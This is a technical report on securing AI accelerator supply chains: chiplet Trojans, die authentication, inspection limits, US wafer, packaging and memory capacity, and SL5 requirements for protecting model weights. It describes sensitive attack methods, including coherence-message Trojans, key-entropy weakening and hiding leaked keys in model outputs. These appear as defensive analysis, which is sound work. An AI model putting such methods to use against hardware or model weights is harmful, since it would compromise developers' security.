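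*Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) warns that one malicious chiplet may compromise a whole system. *2.5D Root of Trust* describes how this could happen in a processor whose cores keep local copies of shared data. The hardware exchanges messages to keep the copies consistent, and these messages don't go through the permission checks that the operating system relies on. A Trojan in one die could exploit this in four steps:

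1. It watches the traffic until the address it wants appears.
2. It claims exclusive ownership of that address, which makes the other cores discard their copies.
3. It collects the acknowledgments that the other cores send back.
4. It writes false data to the main memory.

Every message follows the rules, so the system detects nothing wrong. The die also never needs permission to use the memory it has just changed. A Trojan that sends no forbidden messages can still gather some information by timing how busy the shared connections are. The two compute dies in a B200 work as a single processor with shared memory, so a Trojan in one could probably reach data that the other is using.

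A dedicated security chiplet may not help much, because it can check only the traffic that reaches it and could itself come from a compromised factory. *2.5D Root of Trust* instead relies on monitors in an active interposer, which would need only a 65 or 90 nm process. One kind checks each message that leaves a die against a list of the memory that die may use. Another sits beside the memory and hides traffic from dies that are not authorized to read it. On a 64-core processor design, the checks reduced performance by about 4% on average. Programs that accessed main memory often slowed down more.

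These monitors would be valuable in a system where each die needs only some of the data. They fit AI accelerators less well because a compute die has to read the weights, so any workable list would allow it to. The monitors also stop the system when they detect a forbidden message, and a Trojan could use that to shut down the accelerator at any time.

*Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (Shayan, Basu and Karri, 2020) suggests a different defense. Buyers of ready-made chiplets can't see inside them, so they can't use the usual protections against Trojans during design. Instead, they can use chiplets with different designs for the same job, so that a Trojan in one shows up as a mismatch in their outputs. The paper tests this on an FPGA with a small processor, an image-compression circuit and an encryption circuit. The approach could make sense for the part of an accelerator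 that handles keys, but duplicating the compute dies would at least double the amount of expensive silicon, and few second sources exist.

NSA's rule on unfiltered connections already covers part of the problem. An ordinary commercial die next to an LoA3 chiplet would also have to meet LoA3, unless the designers put an effective filter between the two. Meeting that requirement would remove much of the saving SHIP is meant to achieve.

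The number of dies makes this worse. Suppose that every die in a B200 independently had a 99.9% chance of being clean. The chance that all 74 were clean would be

0.999⁷⁴ ≈ 0.93

so about 7% of the packages would contain an altered die. The dies aren't really independent, since the 64 memory dies presumably share a design and a changed mask could affect all of them at once. The calculation is therefore too pessimistic about how many packages have a problem, and too optimistic about how many bad dies an affected package contains.

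A package can be unsafe even if all 74 of its dies are clean. For example, a memory die might accept maintenance commands from any neighboring die because its designers assumed that the neighbor would check them first, while the neighbor's designers assumed that the memory die would do the checking. Both dies would match their specifications and pass inspection, but an attacker who can send commands through the neighbor could still read the memory. Someone has to examine the dies together to find such a flaw, and a supplier that sells only one of them can't do that.

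### Checking dies and packages

Die authentication guards against swapped dies. In *SAFE-SiP*, each vendor builds a small signature-producing circuit into its die and supplies a reference for the signature. After assembly, the die scrambles its signature so that neither the assembler nor the other vendors can copy it, and a trusted die in the same package compares the result with the reference. The package stores the correct result in write-once memory, repeats the check at every start, and disables a die that doesn't match. Across five processor designs, the scheme increased area by an average of 3.05%.

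Other schemes try to avoid relying on one trusted die. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) spreads the check across several dies that belong to the company assembling the system. *InterPUF* (2026) puts the check in the interposer, where tiny differences in signal delay act as a fingerprint, but its results come from simulations.

Authentication establishes where a die came from but reveals little about what is in it. *SAFE-SiP* acknowledges that a foundry could add a Trojan, leave the signature circuit alone and pass the check. If the foundry added the Trojan by changing a mask, every genuine die would carry it and still authenticate correctly. The method is still useful against a dishonest assembly plant, provided that the memory makers and everyone else agree to build in the circuits.

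X-rays can show how a package fits together without destroying it. Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, examined an Nvidia P100, an older data-center GPU with an interposer. At a resolution of 0.7 microns they could see the larger solder bumps, but not the fine wires in the interposer. They advise that a feature should be two to three times as large as the resolution. By that rule, the 2-micron lines in Intel's bridge would be borderline at 0.7 microns.

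A production-line scanner would show less detail, because a large package has to sit further from the X-ray source. Yahyaei and colleagues simulated one with a resolution of about 7 microns, which should be enough to find an extra die and perhaps a missing bump, but not a rerouted wire. They were looking for manufacturing defects. Nobody appears to have published a test of packages comparable to the Bochum team's test of chips, so there is no good estimate of how often inspectors would notice tampering.

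Electrical tests found no failures in samples of 240 test packages that Poonjolai and colleagues subjected to heat, humidity and 1,500 cycles between −55 and 125 °C. The test package used eight bridges to combine a compute test chip of 825 square millimeters with two stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the method can handle parts of about the size accelerators need. Intel also built a tester for MCP1's radio signals at frequencies up to 40 GHz. Tests like these should catch weak joints and many crude kinds of sabotage, but not a well-made Trojan, which is as reliable as the rest of the chip.

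That leaves provenance records, the kind of data that quantifiable assurance relies on. The Pentagon promoted SHIP in 2020 as "measurably secure", and Intel does record material movements, measurements and process settings. But in 2023, Poonjolai and colleagues wrote that Intel and the Pentagon had only started the assurance analysis. They planned to identify threats, study how Intel already worked and look for gaps. The paper gives detailed results on reliability but none on assurance.

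### SHIP and its successors in 2026

SHIP has succeeded in getting useful parts made. Crum said in 2022 that the prototypes were mainly meant to test a business model in which the Pentagon could keep buying customized parts from ordinary commercial production. MCP1 and MCP2 became part of a product line from Altera, the FPGA company in which Intel sold a majority stake in 2025. In June 2026, Altera (2026) announced the next device in the line, with 45% more logic in the same area and production due in the third quarter. The announcement doesn't mention SHIP, which may be a good sign, since the aim was a product that could survive without the program.

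The Pentagon has also kept paying for new designs. NSTXL's *2024 Microelectronics Commons Call for Projects* lists Intel, Raytheon and Jariet Technologies as winners of a second STEAM PIPE round. HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics* puts the fiscal year 2026 budget request for SHIP's parent program, which covers much more than packaging, at $512.2 million.

DARPA is working on the next step, stacking dies made of different materials. Its Next-Generation Microelectronics Manufacturing program is equipping a plant at the Texas Institute for Electronics. DARPA (2026) wrote in July that designers could already use its first design kit and that the manufacturing steps would become available over the following 18 months. Under the plan in DARPA (2025), the first phase ends in January 2027 and the second, which includes prototypes and more automation, ends in July 2029. Stacking would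 make the packages harder to inspect, because the dies in the middle are hidden from both sides.

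## How many accelerators frontier AI needs and what these programs can make

Factories that can supply the Pentagon may be too small or too old to supply frontier AI developers, who install accelerators by the hundred thousand. SHIP's packages, for example, go into radio receivers and helicopter defenses.

### What developers have installed

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI computing capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the most powerful AI data center in late November 2026. It measures sites in H100-equivalents, multiples of the computing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. The unit makes different chips comparable but doesn't show how many chips must be made. One B300, the 2025 upgrade of the B200, counts as about 2.5 H100s, while Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of one.

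| Site | Users | Installed (H100-equivalents) | Planned total | Accelerators installed (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,824,000 in 2027 | 580,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | No further growth planned | 400,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,746,000 in 2028 | 1.2 to 1.4 million |

The figures in the last column are partly guesswork. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites a company filing that lists about 110,000 B200-type processors and at least 330,000 B300-type ones. The site has since grown by a third, which would bring the total to about 580,000 processors if the new chips are similar. At Abilene, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) counts 302,400 B300s. They supply about three-quarters of the site's computing power, and supplying the rest would take roughly 100,000 B200s.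 At New Carlisle, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running. The site is now 2.7 times as large as it was then.

Projections of planned capacity are much less reliable than estimates of installed capacity. On October 30, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. Estimates for working sites are also approximate, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

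### What the designers produce

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs (mostly B200s and B300s) outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data explains that he counted each Blackwell compute die as a GPU, so his 6 million equals 3 million two-die GPUs.

Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. It sold around 2 million accelerators that quarter if 80% of the revenue came from computing rather than networking and each accelerator brought in $43,000, about the middle of Epoch AI's range for the B300. The true number may be lower because Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, probably costs more. Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter (Shilov 2026,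 *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

Other designers also ship accelerators in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates that Amazon shipped about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025 and that Google shipped about 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026. All of these designers use TSMC's 5 nm or 3 nm process families.

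| Accelerator | TSMC process family | Compute dies | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 5 nm | Two of about 800 mm² | 192 GB |
| Nvidia B300 | 5 nm | Two of about 800 mm² | 288 GB |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3 nm | Two near the size limit | 288 GB |
| Google TPU v7 | 3 nm | Two | 192 GB |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 5 nm | Two | 96 GB |
| AMD MI355X | 3 nm | Eight small ones | 288 GB |

Some newer designs are even bigger. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes a Broadcom chip that combines four 2 nm compute dies with six memory modules. Broadcom's packaging for such chips can hold more than 6,000 square millimeters of silicon and up to 12 HBM stacks.

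### From accelerators to wafers

A common approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

N ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800-square-millimeter die, the result is 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65.

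Not all of these dies will work. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a plausible figure for a mature leading-edge process, the yield formula used earlier for Intel gives

Y = e^(−0.1 × 8) ≈ 0.45

so about 29 of the 65 dies are flawless. A B200 needs two dies, so 100,000 accelerators need 200,000 dies, or about 6,900 wafers. A million accelerators need 69,000.

Salvaging partly defective dies, as Nvidia does with the H100, reduces these numbers. Suppose that 70% of the die consists of repeated processing blocks and that the accelerator can be sold with up to two of them switched off. A defect anywhere in the other 30% still ruins the die. The average die has 0.8 defects, of which 0.56 fall in the repeated blocks and 0.24 elsewhere. If each defect hits a different block, the usable share is

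e^(−0.24) × e^(−0.56) × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56²/2) ≈ 0.79 × 0.98 ≈ 0.77

That raises the number of usable dies per wafer from 29 to 50 and cuts the number of wafers needed to about 4,000 for 100,000 accelerators, or 40,000 for a million. Tolerating more bad blocks would hardly help, because defects in the other 30% of the die limit the yield to 79%. The resulting yield is within the 50% to 85% range that Epoch AI gives as typical for advanced processes.

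Salvaging dies makes inspection slightly harder because two good accelerators of the same model may have different blocks switched off. An inspector who compares their power use has to allow for that.

### Who could make the compute dies

World production is much larger than 69,000 wafers. Epoch AI calculates from TSMC's revenue and estimated prices that TSMC shipped about 3.4 million wafers of its 3 nm and 5 nm families in 2025. A million accelerators would take 1% to 2% of that. The four main American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) together used about 10% of TSMC's advanced capacity, and Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined.

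The accredited factories can't make any of these dies because their newest process is 12 nm. A developer could in theory design an accelerator for 12 nm instead. Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip with a die of about 800 square millimeters, performs up to 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 2,250 trillion for a B200. Matching 100,000 B200s would take 1.8 million V100-class chips, or 36,000 wafers instead of 4,000 at 50 usable dies per wafer. The chips would also use more than five times as much electricity as the B200s. This might be tolerable for a very small cluster, but not for a site that already draws as much power as a city.

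Intel's 18A process is dense enough. At its reported output of 15,000 or 30,000 wafers a month, Intel could make 6,900 wafers in two weeks or less, but that would be enough only if large dies yielded as well as assumed above. If Intel's 70% yield refers to a die of 100 square millimeters, a wafer would have fewer than four flawless accelerator dies. An order for 100,000 accelerators would then need about 53,000 wafers, or 11,000 with the same salvage rules.

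TSMC's Arizona plants are the most realistic American source. When TSMC announced the first plant in 2020, it planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there, but it doesn't appear to publish the actual output. At the planned rate, the plant could make the compute dies for a million B200-type accelerators in two to three and a half months if it made nothing else. Nvidia currently makes perhaps 8 million accelerators a year. That many would require about 320,000 wafers even if Nvidia salvaged partly defective dies, and the plant would make only 240,000 a year.

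The first Arizona plant makes 4 nm chips, which belong to the 5 nm family, so it can produce Blackwell but not Rubin. TSMC said in early 2026 that the second plant, for 3 nm, would begin high-volume production in the second half of 2027. By then Rubin will have been on sale for about a year.

Having a plant in the country doesn't guarantee access to its capacity either. Odell, DiLorenzo and colleagues (2021) warned in *Supply Chain Risk in Leading-Edge Integrated Circuits* that customers such as Apple and Nvidia had nearly filled the world's leading-edge foundries, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to be a priority for TSMC in Arizona. An AI developer with a large order would have a better chance, but Nvidia has already booked capacity. Shilov reports that its commitments to suppliers and customers have risen to $540 billion.

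American chipmaking capacity should keep growing. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) lists $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for TSMC, and $4.7 billion in grants for Samsung. The Department of Commerce estimated that the projects it has funded would raise the US share of leading-edge logic production from zero in 2022 to 20% by 2030. If the estimate is right, fabs in the United States will make enough wafers for several million accelerators a year, but most of those wafers would come from companies that the accreditation rules exclude.

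### Packaging

Packaging capacity is much tighter. TSMC joins compute dies and memory using CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which assembles many packages side by side on a wafer-sized interposer. The two compute dies and eight memory stacks of a B200 cover about 2,570 square millimeters, so about 14 such packages fit on one wafer, according to the approximation for dies per wafer. If 95% of them survive, 100,000 accelerators need about 7,500 packaging wafers and a million need about 75,000.

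B200s need more packaging wafers than compute wafers, and far fewer packaging wafers are available. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC could process about 640,000 packaging wafers in 2025, and that the four American designers used about 87% of them. A million accelerators would have taken 12% of the total. Epoch AI expects capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Larger packages will use up some of the increase, since only a handful of packages with 6,000 square millimeters of silicon each fit on a wafer.

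The United States has little of this packaging capacity. When TSMC began making Blackwell wafers in Arizona in 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona. The packaging company Amkor received a $407 million grant for another and expected to start production there in 2028.

Intel does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but it hasn't published how many accelerator-sized packages it can make. Its 2023 test package held half as many compute dies and a quarter as many memory stacks as a B200. SHIP gave the Pentagon access to Intel's packaging method but doesn't seem to have reserved production anywhere near the scale frontier AI needs.

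### Memory

Memory is harder to get than packaging. In 2025, the four American designers bought about 90% of the world's HBM by value, and 97% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia bought 69% over the year. Any large secure order would have to take memory from an existing customer or wait for the memory makers to expand.

A B200 has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in eight stacks, so 100,000 of them need 19.2 million gigabytes in 800,000 stacks. At about $15 per gigabyte, roughly the 2025 price, that memory costs about $290 million. The memory for a million B200s would cost $2.9 billion, or 8% of the $35 billion high-bandwidth memory market in 2025. A million B300s, which each have 50% more memory, would use 12%.

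HBM also takes more silicon than the compute dies do. Each stack covers about 11 by 11 millimeters, and about 520 dies of that size fit on a wafer. The 6.4 million memory dies in 100,000 B200s would fill more than 12,000 wafers even if every die worked, compared with 4,000 to 6,900 wafers for the compute dies.

Almost none of this silicon is made in the United States. GAO cites an industry estimate that the country made only 3% of the two most common types of memory chip in 2022. Micron has received $6.4 billion in grants for five US projects, and expected its new Idaho plant to produce its first wafers in 2027. SK Hynix has support for a plant in Indiana, but that plant will stack and package HBM using memory dies from South Korea. An accelerator with all-American memory therefore seems impossible to make in volume before 2028, whoever makes its compute dies.

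### Cost, lead time and the accreditation delay

Wafers account for little of an accelerator's price. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer on TSMC's 4 nm process costs $18,500. At that price, the compute dies in a B200-type accelerator cost about $740 with salvage or $1,280 without. Epoch AI also estimates that a whole B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and that Nvidia receives $33,000 to $42,000 for one sold as part of a larger system.

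The National Academies committee estimated that making chips in the United States costs 20% to 30% more. That would add less than $400 to the cost of each accelerator's compute dies. Even if security measures doubled the price of a wafer, the accelerator would cost only 2% to 4% more. A developer could easily afford that, but would have more trouble finding a factory that has spare capacity and would accept the measures.

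A leading-edge wafer typically spends three months or more in the factory, and Epoch AI assumes another ten weeks between the finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator. An order therefore takes about six months before any extra security steps. Waiting for a laboratory to image one compute die at RAVEN's target speed would add another 200 days.

Chip plants take far longer to build than data centers. The Colossus 2 data center grew from about 110,000 accelerators in October 2025 to 440,000 by June 2026. A chip plant takes two to five years to become operational, according to GAO, and some projects with federal grants have milestones as late as 2033. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that continued, it would grow about elevenfold in the two years that even the fastest chip plant takes to build. Growth may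 well slow, though, since the largest site that Epoch AI projected for January 2028 would be only 2.5 times as powerful as Colossus 2 is now.

Accreditation can add years of delay after a factory opens, about five in the case of GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process. Nvidia releases a new or upgraded accelerator almost every year, but new models don't always need a new process. The H100, B200 and B300 all use TSMC's 5 nm family, which entered volume production in 2020. If an accredited factory had offered that family five years later, it could have made the B300 in the year Nvidia launched it. The 3 nm family entered production at the end of 2022, so the same delay would last until the end of 2027, about a year after Rubin's launch.

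The delay alone might therefore put the programs only one generation behind. One case is weak evidence of how long accreditation usually takes, and it may reflect GlobalFoundries' priorities more than DMEA's. The bigger obstacle is that Intel is the only eligible company still developing leading-edge processes. Its 18A process went into products around the start of 2026, so a five-year wait would end around 2031, three years after Intel plans to start high-volume production of 14A.

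Epoch AI's projection of the chips at Cedar Rapids implies that it counts one Rubin as almost nine H100s, or about three and a half B300s. A developer who had to stay just one generation behind, with B300s, would need about three and a half times as many accelerators for the same work, with a proportional increase in the dies and packages to check.

Accelerators remain useful after newer ones appear. Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years, so a secure cluster could run for several years on one purchase. The yearly cycle matters most to developers competing to train the best model, because they need the newest chips in large numbers. A cluster that only runs finished models can use older chips, though it will need more electricity and floor space.

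### Three sizes of order

A small cluster for running a model securely might have about 1,000 B200-type accelerators, or 14 of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks. Each rack has almost 14 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough to hold a model with several trillion parameters at one byte each. The cluster could so run at least 14 copies of such a model, but it couldn't serve all of a frontier developer's users.

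A frontier training run might use 400,000 accelerators, about as many as the Abilene data center has. This is an upper estimate for a run at that site, since a developer may divide a data center among several jobs.

A developer's whole fleet is harder to count because companies share sites. The sites other than Colossus 2 where Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, based on figures from around June for some of them. Including all of Colossus 2 brings the total to 3.2 million. These two totals equal between 700,000 and 1.3 million B200-type accelerators, so a million is a reasonable round number. A million would be about a sixth of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2026, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

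| | Secure inference cluster | Frontier training run | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Compute wafers | 40 to 69 | 16,000 to 28,000 | 40,000 to 69,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 75 | 30,000 | 75,000 |
| HBM stacks | 8,000 | 3.2 million | 8 million |
| Accelerator cost | $33 to $42 million | $13 to $17 billion | $33 to $42 billion |

The tightest limit depends on the supplier, for both the training run and the fleet. The accredited factories can't make the accelerators at any volume because their process nodes aren't advanced enough. At Intel, the main limits are the yield of large dies and the demand for its own processors. TSMC's Arizona plants could make the compute dies in time, but American packaging capacity is too small and American HBM isn't yet made in volume. A developer who accepts packaging in Taiwan and memory from South Korea can get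 the accelerators, but most of their dies would come from places where the American programs have no control.

Capacity would not be an obstacle to an order of 1,000 accelerators. The compute dies would fill at most three batches of 25 wafers. Even with the pessimistic yield for Intel, they would take about a day of 18A production. The order would include only about $3 million of HBM.

The problem at this size is the fixed cost of design. If a new accelerator cost $500 million to design, that would add $500,000 to the cost of each accelerator in a cluster of 1,000, but only $500 in a fleet of a million. A small cluster therefore has to use a commercial design, and its buyer has as little influence over the suppliers as the Pentagon does. SK Hynix or Micron has little reason to open its production records for a $3 million order. A developer buying a million accelerators could probably insist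 on seeing those records, but no secure supply chain could fill the order.

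## What protecting model weights would demand of an accelerator

Encryption protects a model's weights on a disk or a cable, but the accelerator needs them decrypted to run the model. Computing on encrypted numbers is possible but still too slow for AI, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference. The decrypted weights therefore sit in the accelerator's memory and pass through its compute dies.

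Confidential computing is the main way to guard them there. It creates a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read, even if an attacker controls the operating system. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, describe a version for accelerators that works roughly like this:

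1. The accelerator starts up, checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, and records what it loaded.
2. It signs that record with an identity key built into the chip. This step is called attestation.
3. Whoever holds the weights checks the signature and the record, then sends the weights in encrypted form.
4. The accelerator shuts the host computer out of part of its memory, decrypts the weights there and runs the model.
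5. It encrypts its results before the host can touch that memory again.

Every step relies on the chip that carries it out. A hardware Trojan could make the accelerator accept firmware with an attacker's signature in step 1, or leave the host a way into the memory in step 4. It could also weaken the keys, for example by making all but 40 of a key's 256 random bits predictable to the attacker. That would leave 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys, and a computer testing a billion per second could try them all in about 18 minutes. The keys could still pass statistical tests for randomness, and the chip would send no suspicious traffic.

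The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, so stealing a model with a Trojan usually also requires another means of access, such as a stolen drive, malware on the host or a tap on a cable.

### What Security Level 5 asks of hardware

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. A system at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The levels are cumulative, so SL5 includes the requirements of SL4. These are the ones that bear most on chips:

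| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| SL4 | A trusted execution environment that resists physical attack, creates the key for the weights itself and runs only audited, signed code |
| SL4 | Simple, specialized hardware on every outside connection, which can't run arbitrary programs |
| SL4 | A hardware limit on outgoing data, for example 5% of the size of the weights per year |
| SL4 | Source-code audits of all hardware |
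| SL5 | Formal verification (mathematical proof of correctness) of the components most critical to security |
| SL5 | Hardware only from inside the company or from suppliers that a highly reliable source, such as the national security agencies, has vetted and recommended |

RAND also gives two options for storing the weights at SL5, a completely isolated network or a new kind of hardware security module. Hardware security modules are tamper-resistant devices that use secrets without releasing them. Existing ones protect keys, but the new kind would hold the whole model and allow only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND knew of no such device. It wants the enclosure to meet "Security Level 6" of the federal standard FIPS 140-3, but the standard has only four levels, so it is unclear how strong the enclosure should be.

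RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. SL5's audit requirement already ruled out most accelerators, since RAND called GPUs and network cards "a particularly large gap". The rule on suppliers is harder still. An AI company that designs its own accelerator still has TSMC make it, and RAND's wording doesn't settle whether such a chip counts as developed internally.

Thiergart and colleagues go further than RAND in what they require of the accelerator. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want accelerators to encrypt all traffic between them and to have tamper protection around the compute cores, memory and key store. The accelerator must also control its own memory isolation. Nvidia's Blackwell doesn't meet this requirement because it relies on a protected area of the host's central processor. Commercial vendors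 also generally don't promise protection against physical attacks.

Signed code isn't enough either, because an attacker who controls the host might combine several permitted operations to copy out the weights. The draft suggests having the firmware check that operations run in an approved order, as Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does. The alternative is to merge operations into larger blocks that developers have checked in advance.

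Most developers would have to solve these problems for several kinds of chip, because the weights are only as safe as they are on the least secure chip that holds them. elsiejang1 notes in the newsletter post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing.

The draft's supply-chain recommendations are milder than RAND's. It mostly refers to general NIST guidance and recommends a variety of suppliers "where feasible". Developers would test a sample of accelerators to check that the security features work. Such a test would expose an accelerator that accepts unsigned firmware, but not one that accepts an attacker's secret signature in addition to the legitimate one. Thiergart and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing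 can install backdoors "that bypass all other security mechanisms". They also list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

Other recent work would have accelerators do more than protect model weights. RAND (2026) has extended its framework to other secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) propose using accelerators to help verify what developers are doing. If governments came to rely on such checks, states would have another reason to tamper with the chips.

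### A secret design and a secret loaded later

The Trusted Foundry was built to hide government-owned designs, such as that of a radar chip, from outsiders, which is a different problem from protecting model weights. Coleman's panel said that the program by itself offers no assurance beyond secrecy. That is a little harsh, since accredited suppliers also control changes to masks and files.

An accelerator vendor owns the design and sells the chip to thousands of customers, and the developer later loads its secret model weights onto the chip. The developer needs the design to be free of hidden malicious functions and the chip to match the design, but does not need the design to stay secret.

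The manufacturer also keeps some control after the sale. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This stops someone in the data center from installing malicious firmware, but a spy who stole the manufacturer's signing key could sign firmware that turns off memory isolation on any accelerator of that model. RAND cites hundreds of malicious programs that attackers signed with keys stolen from Microsoft. Accelerators could require a second signature from their owner, so that stealing the manufacturer's key wouldn't be enough.

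Identity keys have a similar weakness. If a test house programs them into the chips, a dishonest employee could keep copies. An attacker with a copied key could then make their own computer pass attestation as a genuine accelerator and receive the weights. A chip can instead generate its own key, which no person sees, but the key is then secure only if the chip's random numbers are unpredictable.

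### How the Pentagon's methods measure up

The next table rates how well each method would protect an accelerator's integrity if the suppliers agreed to take part. The last column rates how far each method would guarantee a supply of accelerators. All the ratings are rough judgments.

| Method | Design and purchased blocks | Masks and wafers | Packaging and memory | Firmware | Keys | Guaranteed supply |
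|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited suppliers | Some | Some | Little | None | Little | None |
| Split manufacturing | None | Little | None | None | None | None |
| Inspecting finished chips | None | Some | Some | None | None | None |
| Design and production data | Some | Some | Little | None | Little | None |
| Intel and the Secure Enclave | Little | Unknown | Little | None | None | Some |
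| SHIP packaging | None | None | Some | None | None | Little |

The design stage gets some coverage because reviewers can examine the code before tape-out. An accelerator vendor could adopt NSA's published process for reviewing purchased design blocks at each of the agency's three levels of assurance. Inspection provides no coverage of this stage because it uses the design files as its reference.

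More methods cover wafers than any other part of production, but each has a large gap. Accreditation depends on cleared staff, inspection covers only samples, and production data is reliable only if the foundry is honest. Split manufacturing is less useful because anyone can buy an accelerator and trace the wires that were hidden from the foundry. X-rays can reveal an extra die in the package, but no one has applied any of these methods to the South Korean memory dies that make up most of an accelerator.

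The columns for firmware and keys are nearly empty. This is less of a problem for defense programs, which can load their own firmware and keys after the chip leaves the factory. An accelerator arrives with the vendor's firmware and, often, an identity key already inside, so the developer depends on how well the vendor guards its signing keys, even if the factory is perfectly secure.

The government has considered owning a chip factory again, but the Defense Science Board found that the Pentagon could not afford the capital cost of maintaining its own Trusted Foundry. That leaves Intel's program as the only one of these with a process dense enough for modern accelerators.

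### Small trusted chips around the accelerator

None of these methods can verify that a whole accelerator is trustworthy, but a developer may not need that. The developer could treat the accelerator as untrusted and surround it with small, carefully checked chips.

RAND proposes such chips for the cluster's connections to the outside. A simple FPGA or custom chip would pass requests in and answers out, and drop everything else. It could also enforce the limit on outgoing data. For a model with two trillion parameters at one byte each, a limit of 5% of the weights per year is 100 gigabytes, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second. A chip made on a 1990s process could handle that rate.

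Such a limit would allow roughly 800 tokens (word fragments) a second, enough for a few dozen conversations at once. That might suit a research cluster but not a public chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed that work. Each view could be right for different uses of a model.

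The limit doesn't protect keys. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so it would fit into a hundredth of a second of permitted traffic, and a Trojan could hide it in small variations in the model's answers. An attacker could use the stolen key if they also had the encrypted weights, perhaps from a stolen drive. Under the plan in Thiergart and colleagues, developers would move weights between sites on such drives, because the limit rules out sending the weights over a network.

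RAND and the Task Force both put the key store inside the accelerator, but a small, separate trusted chip could instead generate the keys from its own random numbers and never release the ones for the drives. When a drive arrived, the chip would decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them with a temporary key for the accelerators. At one gigabyte a second, this would take about half an hour for a two-terabyte model. A Trojan in the accelerator could then leak only the temporary key, which wouldn't decrypt the drive.

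Links between buildings need encryption too. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. But both suppliers may buy their chips from the same foundry. Using chips from an accredited foundry in one of the devices would remove that shared weakness.

The Pentagon's programs are well suited to chips like these. A 300 mm wafer holds about 6,850 dies of 10 square millimeters each. A fleet of a million accelerators fills about 14,000 racks, so three wafers would supply one chip per rack, and about 150 would supply one per accelerator.

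A small chip is also practical to inspect. The Bochum researchers found every planted change in their 90 nm chip, and at the speed they imaged it, one layer of a 10-square-millimeter die would take about a week. The developer would own the design files and could leave out the lookalike cells that fool inspectors. Formal verification is much more realistic for a small chip than for one with 100 billion transistors.

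For an AI developer, access to the Trusted Foundry program is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. The National Academies committee estimated that even a simple chip may need about 100 engineers, but a frontier developer could pay for that. Thiergart and colleagues write that the program could be useful for some components, but that private companies can't use it unless they are contracting for the government. A developer would therefore need the government's cooperation to get Trusted handling for its chips.

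Small trusted chips placed around an accelerator mainly control what can leave it. The accelerator itself remains exposed, and it still holds the decrypted weights. A Trojan there could pass the weights to malware on the host, hide small amounts of them in permitted answers, or corrupt the model's work.

### Isolating the whole cluster

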